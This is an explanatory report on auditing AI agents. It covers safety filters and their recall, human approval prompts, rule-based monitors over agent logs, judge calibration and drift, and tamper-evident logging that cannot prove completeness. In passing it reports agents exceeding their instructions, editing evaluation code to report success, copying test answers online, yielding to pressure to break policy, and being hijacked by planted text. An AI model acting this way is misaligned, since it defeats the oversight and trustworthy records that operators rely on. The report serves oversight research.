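- Estimated misses: 998,000 × 3/10,000 ≈ 299, or about 300
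- Precision, the share of blocks that were right: 1,400 / 2,000 = 70%
- Recall, the share of bad requests that the filter blocked: 1,400 / (1,400 + 299) ≈ 82%

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three cases. The standard 95% range for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.77. (If the true average were 0.62 per sample, three or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time.) Each case in the sample stands for 99.8 unblocked requests, so the range for the misses is about 62 to 875:

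- Highest recall: 1,400 / (1,400 + 62) ≈ 96%
- Lowest recall: 1,400 / (1,400 + 875) ≈ 62%

A sample of 100,000 with 30 misses would narrow the range to about 77% to 87%, at ten times the reading.

All of this assumes correct labels, and small labelling errors can have a large effect because nearly all unblocked requests are harmless. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as bad, they add about 10 false cases to the 3 real ones, and the estimated recall drops from 82% to 52% even though the filter hasn't changed.

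Sankar and colleagues had a language model look for rule violations in runs that their filter had already checked. In the 88 runs it flagged, their audit found 18 activations of mobile roaming that the model had wrongly reported as violations. The activations were allowed because the customer's line was abroad, which the filter had taken into account and the model had missed.

The 1,400 correct blocks are also less certain than they look. When a filter stops an e-mail, nobody finds out whether the e-mail would have done any harm, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Reviewers have to judge from the e-mail's content instead. To check the filter, an operator could let through a small random share of the requests it would block and see what happens. That may be acceptable for ten-euro refunds, but not for confidential data.

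Anthropic's 17% miss rate has the same problem. It is based on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a filter is most likely to miss. Even for actions that people do notice, the sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

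### What a click on "approve" proves

A person who must approve an action is also a filter, and an auditor needs to know the same things about that person's decisions. In the Friday log, someone using user 17's account clicked "approve" three seconds after the request appeared. The screen showed the amount and the order number, but not the filter's reason for blocking the refund. Although the log is good evidence that somebody pressed the button, it is poor evidence that the shift manager understood the request.

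Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users are more selective about the plans that the agent presents, and reject 39% of them.

A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

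The 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects and because Anthropic published the study to justify making the automatic filter the default. These reasons less easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that an approval late in a long run deserves less weight than an early one.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic filter. Both figures leave out harmful sessions that the systems didn't flag. If the systems flag sessions with the automatic filter more readily for minor matters, that alone would lower the filter's percentage.

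Independent studies also find that users often approve agents' actions with little or no review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

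An approval record is more useful if it includes the exact text and options shown on the screen, when the request appeared, and when the person answered. Surapani and colleagues also propose showing the reviewer which sources influenced the request. They point out that a digital signature proves that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person understood or intended the particular effect.

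The record also has to show how far an approval extends. If a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, the log attributes that decision to the user but labels later calls under the same rule "config". One approval may cover hundreds of actions whose entries don't refer to it. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either chosen this option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

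An agent that retries or resumes after a crash may also use one approval several times, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness count the uses of each approval. LEANGUARD accepts a customer's confirmation only once, only for the exact call the customer confirmed, and only while the relevant data remain unchanged.

### A test on logs without approvals

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rule-based monitor can do with the logs that researchers already share. They used MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against logical rules, to check recorded runs from three collections without rerunning any agents.

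They wrote five general rules, one for each type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing the settings of devices. Each rule requires an approval earlier in the run. For deletions and other destructive actions, the rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)),

which means that at every point in the run, any destructive action a must have an approval at some earlier point.

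The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tests that check whether planted text can hijack an agent. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Among harmless banking tasks, they flagged 79.2%.

The rules were limited mainly by what the logs recorded. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 runs in the second collection and 2 of 571 in the third. Without recorded approvals, a rule that flags unapproved payments flags every payment, and a simple list of risky tool names would give the same result. None of the collections had timestamps, only the order of events. A rule that consent expires after 24 hours can't work on such a log, so the researchers had to write artificial logs to test rules of that kind.

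More detail about each action helped. When a rule flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data, the false alarm rate on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement also held across runs from many other models.

The 29.3% comes from only 123 runs in research tests, so it is not an estimate for commercial systems. A flag on a recorded run also doesn't show that a live agent would have failed its task. The false alarms have a more general cause, a lack of approval records, which also explains those from the ordinary trace that Shah and Kathrotia tested.

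Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action. They add that the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve an action. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so no approval could have followed a proposed action. In τ-bench, where agents must ask customers for permission before changing an order or booking, the customer gave permission before the change in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs. That permission was in the conversation text, because none of the 26 tools recorded approvals.

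## Recording scores and knowing what they mean

The shop's filter allowed a 900-euro refund with a score of 0.42 on Thursday and blocked another with 0.61 on Friday. The meaning of these scores depends on how the scorer produces them, which cases it has been tested on, and what has changed since those tests, so the same score can mean different things at different times.

### Where the number comes from

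A classifier calculates its score directly from a text. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a safety classifier that condenses a request and its answer into one list of numbers and compares the list with reference points for safe and for harmful content. If z_safe and z_harm measure the two similarities, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_harm − z_safe)).

The formula always gives a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.42 means only that z_harm is 0.32 lower than z_safe. Other classifiers are language models that have to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability they assign to "unsafe". Probes, which score a model's internal activations instead of text, use similar arithmetic.

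A model acting as a judge receives the material and a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions. It writes its score as text, often with reasons, and a small program called a parser extracts the number. A second call on the same material may return a different number. The reasons and the number can also disagree. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a stress test of judges, reports that this often happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of tasks, but not with the other models tested.

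A task grader is usually ordinary code that runs tests or compares the result with an answer key. It grades consistently, but the key may be wrong.

An auditor needs more than the number:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Raw value and the judge's full text | Rounding hides close calls, and nobody can compare the reasons with the score |
| Threshold in force | The auditor can't tell why 0.42 led to "allow" |
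| Scorer version, prompt and settings | Scores from different scorers look comparable |
| Exact input | The auditor may judge the scorer on information it never received |
| Rubric or answer key | The auditor can't tell a bad answer from a bad grading rule |
| Parser status and fallback rule | A default value looks like a verdict |
| Component scores and single votes | A total conceals which part failed |

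Without the parser field, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) couldn't fully interpret one of the results in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But when the parser couldn't read a first-round verdict, the software entered "A". They had kept neither the raw responses nor a record of parser failures, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

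Logs need to record the components of a total score as well as the total, for a similar reason. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita et al., 2026) combines ten scores into one "trust score" out of 100, using weights not yet calibrated on data. If security or either of two other components falls below 30, it caps the total at 30. An agent with 20 for security and 95 for everything else would have a weighted average of 89 but a reported score of 30, which an agent that is mediocre throughout could also get.

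### Why 0.42 need not mean 42%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often cases with that score turn out to be bad:

P(bad | score = s) = s, for every s.

If the refund filter were calibrated, 42% of the refunds with a score of 0.42 would be bad. The only way to check is to collect many scored refunds and find out which were bad.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

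ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, conf(b) is the average confidence and acc(b) is the share of correct predictions. A score of 0.42 counts as a prediction of "harmless" with 58% confidence.

Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 old refunds. For 800 of them, confidence and accuracy differ by 2 percentage points. The other 200 scored about 0.42, but only 12 of them were bad. A refund with that score in this shop therefore has a 6% chance of being bad, which is a gap of 36 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 36 = 8.8 points, which is much smaller than the error for scores near 0.42.

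In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 13 safety classifiers on seven datasets. Average error ranged from 8.75%, for their own classifier, to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B had an error of 3.2% on one dataset and 26.9% on another, so a vendor's calibration figure is a poor guide to how the classifier will do on a shop's refunds.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair, because a classifier can rank cases well even if its scores are too high or too low. Na reduced one classifier's error from 4.3% to 1.5% by rescaling its scores with a single constant. Rescaling doesn't work if the scores hardly vary. Na also tested a guard that reasons in writing before it decides, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing. With false alarms limited to 1%, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Na tested only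 one such guard and was presenting a rival design, so other reasoning guards may do better.

### Rare events and the choice of threshold

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose 0.1% of refunds are bad, and the filter flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 refunds:

- 100 are bad, and the filter flags 90 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 999 of them
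- 90 of the 1,089 flagged refunds are bad, or about 8%

If 10% of refunds were bad, about 91% of the refunds flagged by the same filter would be bad. Any explanation of what a flag means should therefore include the base rate, which is the share of bad cases in the traffic.

It also affects the score itself. The classifier that Lek and colleagues built turns its evidence into a probability on the assumption that harmful and harmless cases are equally common. If the refund filter does the same, and only 0.1% of refunds are bad, the auditor has to correct the odds:

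(0.42 / 0.58) × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0007, or a chance of about 0.07%.

This is slightly less than the chance for an average refund. The same 0.42 in the log could therefore mean a chance of 42%, 6% or 0.07%.

Which of these is right determines whether the filter should have let the refund through. Say a bad refund costs the shop the full 900 euros, and wrongly blocking a good one costs 20 euros in staff time and annoyance. If p is the true chance that the refund is bad, blocking is cheaper when

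900 × p > 20 × (1 − p), so when p is above 2.2%.

The shop should have blocked Thursday's refund if 0.42 meant 42% or 6%, and paid it if 0.42 meant 0.07%. For a 9-euro refund, the break-even point is 69%. A threshold of 0.50 can't be right for both refunds unless the score takes the amount into account.

The score also doesn't reflect anything the filter didn't receive. If the filter's input was as limited on Thursday as on Friday, it didn't include the unendorsed e-mail behind the 900-euro limit.

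### When the same number changes its meaning

Scores drift if the scorer changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe a judge as

s = g(w · z + b),

where z holds the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w the weight of each, b a general strictness or leniency, and g the conversion to the final scale. An update can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different response.

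| What changes | Effect on scores | Clearest example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | All shift, the order stays | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6: more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| w | Some cases swap places | Gemma 3 to 4: stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Score the old cases again |
| g | Scores bunch together | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2: 93% of scores on a single value | Don't use the new judge |

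The new Mistral version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so a reader of its comments would not have noticed that its scores had become useless. After the update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. The update accounts for only 14 percentage points of this change, and the rest also occurs when the same version scores everything twice.

Commercial judges drift too. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of 48 test proposals crossed the threshold. In the full set, 33% did, so the small test detected the shift but understated it.

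Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that scores shifted in all five model version changes tested on 977 Brazilian student essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a steep drop in scores even if its students wrote equally well in both. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, while the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

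Fixed cases with human labels also help to show whether the agent or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that a change in the agent affects only the scores of new cases, while a change in the judge affects the scores of the fixed cases too.

This method misses drift in the traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people because different cases arrive. A fixed set of old cases contains none of the new kind, so people have to keep labelling fresh ones. The new cases can come from the agent itself. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on newer models' answers on answers from older models. Depending on the training method, they did slightly worse or better than judges trained on the older models' answers.

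### How consistent model judges are

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, the newest from spring 2026. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, most models agreed with people in 80–85% of cases. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. According to Norman and colleagues, 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance.

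Correcting for chance can't explain the whole difference, because with a chance rate of one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the difference probably comes from how judges handle ties. The spread between judges is more informative. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

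A judge can also be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but it also had the strongest preference for answers in one position. When every pair was shown in both orders, it split its choices between the two positions about 69 to 31, while an unbiased judge would have split them evenly. Swapping the answers revealed this bias, which repeated calls in the same order would have missed.

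More votes help little if the judges make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B for one, three and five votes per case, its accuracy on a difficult test was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%.

Judges may also differ in how high they score the same work. Sunkavalli's 12 judges gave the same essays average scores that differed by up to 219 points, although their scores all had a similar correlation with the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, based on the human scores. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-graded essays reduced wrongful fails to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

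In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored 200 samples, and their agreement on one metric was far below the conventional minimum. These results are compatible because a ranking of models averages over many answers, so individual errors partly cancel out. An auditor investigating one refund has only one score for one action, so any error in that score isn't averaged out.

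### What reading the logs does to a test score

Tests of AI agents usually reduce each run to a pass or a fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that nobody should trust the resulting scores without reading the logs, because three inferences can fail:

- From the score to the agent's ability (internal validity). Web-browsing agents have found a test's answers online and copied them, which makes the score too high. Missing tools or faulty grading make it too low.
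- From ability in a test to usefulness in practice (external validity). About half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test, would be rejected by the people who maintain the software.
- From ability to safe use (safety evaluation). In one study of web agents, nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a breach of policy.

People found several grading errors only by reading the logs. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

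The paper's main case study concerns the airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's policy. The score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. If it succeeded c_i times in n_i attempts at task i, then for T tasks

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ_i C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts has a pass^5 of about 33%.

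Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often. They gave two models the logs, the policy and the answer key, asked them whether each failure was the agent's fault, and then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

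The flaws are well supported, since a team at Amazon had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks. The size of the correction is less certain because Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks instead of regrading them. If all tasks count equally, the two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the removed half, and removing a half that nearly all agents fail always roughly doubles the average. Agents might have scored above or below 40% on repaired versions of those tasks.

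The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had about the same pass^5. On the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. A shop choosing between them to handle refunds would care more about this difference than about the score.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tests isn't enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. The case study partly confirms the objection that models which read logs make mistakes just as judges do. The manual check found 25 flawed tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of them. The models missed very few flawed tasks, so they are useful for choosing what people should read, but people still need to do the reading.

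### When a score becomes a target

All these checks rely on nobody trying to get a particular score. Selecting for high scores, whether by an agent or its developer, favours scoring errors that raise the score as well as good work. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of what they had done.

Selection can have this effect even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent. If a developer generates 100 bad answers and keeps any that the judge approves, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in safety tests that select outputs by a judge's score, and corrected the reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision.

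The damage depends on how hard someone optimises. Zhang and Yang also had proposals revised over six rounds using a judge's feedback. They found no sign that the revisions exploited that judge's particular errors, although their test could have missed a small effect.

The harness should log every attempt and its score, including attempts that the agent or developer discarded. If it logs only the last score, a refund that scored 0.42 on the first attempt looks the same as one that scored 0.61, 0.55 and then 0.42 as the agent reworded its request.

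## Proving that a log has not been changed, and why that does not prove it complete

An auditor who receives the refund log months later needs to know whether its five lines still read as they did on that Thursday. The text alone can't show this, and many agents keep their log in an ordinary file that other programs can overwrite. The auditor can check cryptographically, with little computation, provided someone took precautions at the time. This check establishes integrity, meaning that nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the harness wrote them. It does not establish completeness, meaning that every event of the kinds the log covers was recorded.

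### Hash chains

The hashes that identify documents in a log can also protect the log itself. A hash function H, such as the widely used SHA-256 with its 32-byte hashes, gives an unrelated result if even one character of the text changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

where e_i is entry i, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. For the refund log, the harness computes h₁ from the e-mail entry, then h₂ from h₁ and the memory write, and so on up to h₅, which depends on all five lines. If someone later changes 900 euros to 90 in line 2, recomputing the chain gives a different h₂, and therefore different values for h₃, h₄ and h₅. Removing a line or swapping two has the same effect. An auditor who has h₅ from that Thursday can check the whole log against it, and one such value would also be enough for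 a log of a million lines.

The auditor has to get the hash h₅ from a source the suspect couldn't alter. The hash function H is public, so anyone who controls the entire log can change it and compute a valid chain for the new version. A chain supplied with the log therefore proves very little unless the auditor has a separately obtained hash to compare it to.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta used linked hashes to timestamp documents. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) adapted the idea to a machine that keeps its own log, contacts a trusted server only occasionally, and that an attacker may later take over. The machine and the server share a secret key at the start. For each entry, the machine uses the key to compute an authentication tag, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after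 entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, and so can't produce valid tags for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The server has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every tag.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls everything it writes from then on. They also note that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting entries, and reveals the deletion only when the machine next contacts the server. In an e-mail quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". That condition is hard to meet when an AI agent's harness, tools and log all run on one machine.

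### Merkle trees and their two proofs

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the auditor needs every link between that entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that checking a random entry in a log of 80 million takes 40 million hashes on average. At the 20 bytes per hash they used, that is 800 megabytes. They arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree instead.

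The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The tree below follows an example from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined, and the other names work the same way.

```
                root
              /      \
         H1234        H567
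        /     \      /    \
      H12     H34   H56    H7
     /  \    /  \   /  \    |
    H1  H2  H3  H4 H5  H6   |
    |   |   |   |  |   |    |
    1   2   3   4  5   6    7
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the operator gives the auditor the entry itself and the hashes H3, H12 and H567. The auditor then:

1. hashes entry 4 to get H4
2. combines H3 and H4 into H34
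3. combines H12 and H34 into H1234
4. combines H1234 and H567, and compares the result with a root obtained earlier

If the two match, entry 4 was in the log in exactly this form when the operator issued that root. The auditor didn't have to read any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor kept H1234, the root from when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies H567. If H1234 and H567 combine into today's root, the first four entries are unchanged and everything new comes after them. If the old log had six entries instead, the proof consists of H1234, H56 and H7. The first two must combine into the old root, and all three into the new one.

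Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 80 million entries needs at most 27 hashes, because 80 million is between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 864 bytes. The prototype that Crosby and Wallach built returned about 3,100 bytes. It used 20-byte hashes, each with another 20 bytes of labels for searching the log, and a proof could contain up to twice as many hashes because it also covered the path to the newest entry. The hashes and labels could therefore take up to 2 × 27 × 40 = 2,160 bytes, and the proof also included the event. A 3,100-byte proof is still about 250,000 times smaller than the 800 megabytes.

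Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, uses such trees for the certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. The organisations that issue certificates enter them in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they did not request. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same kind of tree to the actions of AI agents. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each).

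Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that nobody will ask for these proofs can change the log without being detected. An operator could also show different auditors different versions of the log, each with valid hashes, and the auditors would notice only if they compared root hashes. The Certificate Transparency specification leaves that comparison to other mechanisms, so Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

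### Signatures, timestamps and outside copies

How much a matching root proves depends on who vouches for it and who kept it. The table draws on a comparison in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) and on the list of trusted parties that *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) gives for a system that seals records of agent runs.

| Protection | What it adds | Whom or what one must still trust |
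|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature on the root | The operator can't easily disown this version | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Timestamp from an outside authority | The root existed no later than the stated time | The authority's clock and key |
| Copy of the root with an auditor or customer | The operator can't replace the log unnoticed | The person holding the copy |
| Public log whose roots independent witnesses also sign | Different auditors get the same version | The log's operator and enough of the witnesses |
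| Root on a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers | The parties needn't agree on an intermediary in advance | The blockchain staying available and unchangeable |

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, stresses that a timestamp shows a log existed "no later than" the stamped time. If the shop timestamps Thursday's log on Friday morning, the timestamp can't reveal an edit made on Thursday night or show that the entries were accurate when the software captured them.

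Every protection in the table still requires trusting whoever captures the events. In NovaFabric, someone with the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check will detect it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined several of these protections in a prototype that intercepts each tool call. Each log entry has fields for the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources in the context, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because model providers may prohibit logging it.

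The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, typically 100 events. It then chains the batches too:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

where M_t is the Merkle root of batch t. Only R_t and a pointer to the previous batch go onto a public blockchain. The operator can keep the content encrypted and give an auditor the keys to individual events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows the share of changes that each set of protections detected.

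| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The 100% figures follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

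The protection takes little time, storage or money. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, but an operator could do that in the background. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries without outside protection. Batches of 10 reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

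Structured fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for one policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared the recorder with plain text rather than a commercial logging product.

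Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If an action bypasses the software that intercepts tool calls, the recorder never receives it. The chain of batches shows when a batch is missing, but not when an event was never added to a batch.

### Why an intact log can't show that nothing else happened

The gap in Agent Flight Recorder is common to every log that the audited party writes about itself. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with an invented firm that states that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. More precisely, the claim is that each external e-mail with an attachment in March had a grant, a permission that a person approved beforehand and an authorisation server recorded. The argument goes as follows:

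1. The agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may leave an action out.
2. Signatures, hashes and outside copies protect only the entries that the team submits.
3. In one possible history, the agent sends e-mails a and b, both with grants, and the log lists both.
4. In another, the agent also sends e-mail c without a grant, and c never reaches the log. The log is identical to the first one, and every signature and hash is valid.
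5. An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
6. An auditor who must never give a wrong verdict therefore has to answer "undecidable".

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. One authentic record of an unlogged e-mail is enough to refute the claim that the log lists every e-mail the agent sent. Refuting the claim that a grant covered every e-mail the agent sent takes an authentic record of an e-mail and a complete log of grants in which none covers it.

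The record also has to identify who acted. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three e-mails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log is incomplete if the agent sent the fourth. But a person could have sent it from that account, so the verdict on that e-mail is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

Zhao assumes that the audited team may omit actions but never invents any. Dropping this assumption strengthens the first result, because the auditor has more possible histories to rule out, but it weakens refutation, because refutation would have to rely on entries that someone else wrote.

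A more serious objection is that the proof requires certainty. Financial auditors draw conclusions from samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao's model includes neither practice. A log from a well-tested harness is some evidence that nothing else happened, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often harnesses omit events, and measuring that requires a second source.

### An experiment with 28 false records

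Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Hearsay*, which Zhao cites. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider's harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 faults.

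The chain's failure was predictable, since a hash of a false entry is as valid as a hash of a true one. It was less obvious how reliably an outside ledger would work, and Dai and colleagues tested this at length. Their ledger records the traffic between harness and model, as well as the processes started and files changed on the machine. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. An event that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's log, and an entry that appears only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

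An auditor normally has a single log and no original to compare it with. Under these conditions, the method found 109 of 115 alterations in logs of five formats, but it also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these concerned a run's final tool output, which the harness logs but never sends back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the model traffic. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had written some of them after looking at these logs. They therefore fixed the rules before testing the method on 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. It found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented entries in the 84 unaltered logs.

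It correctly reported omissions in some of the unaltered logs, even though those logs looked complete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. When Dai and colleagues gave single logs to three models, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, with three judging each log by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Omissions were especially hard to detect. Claude judged 7 of 14 Aider logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

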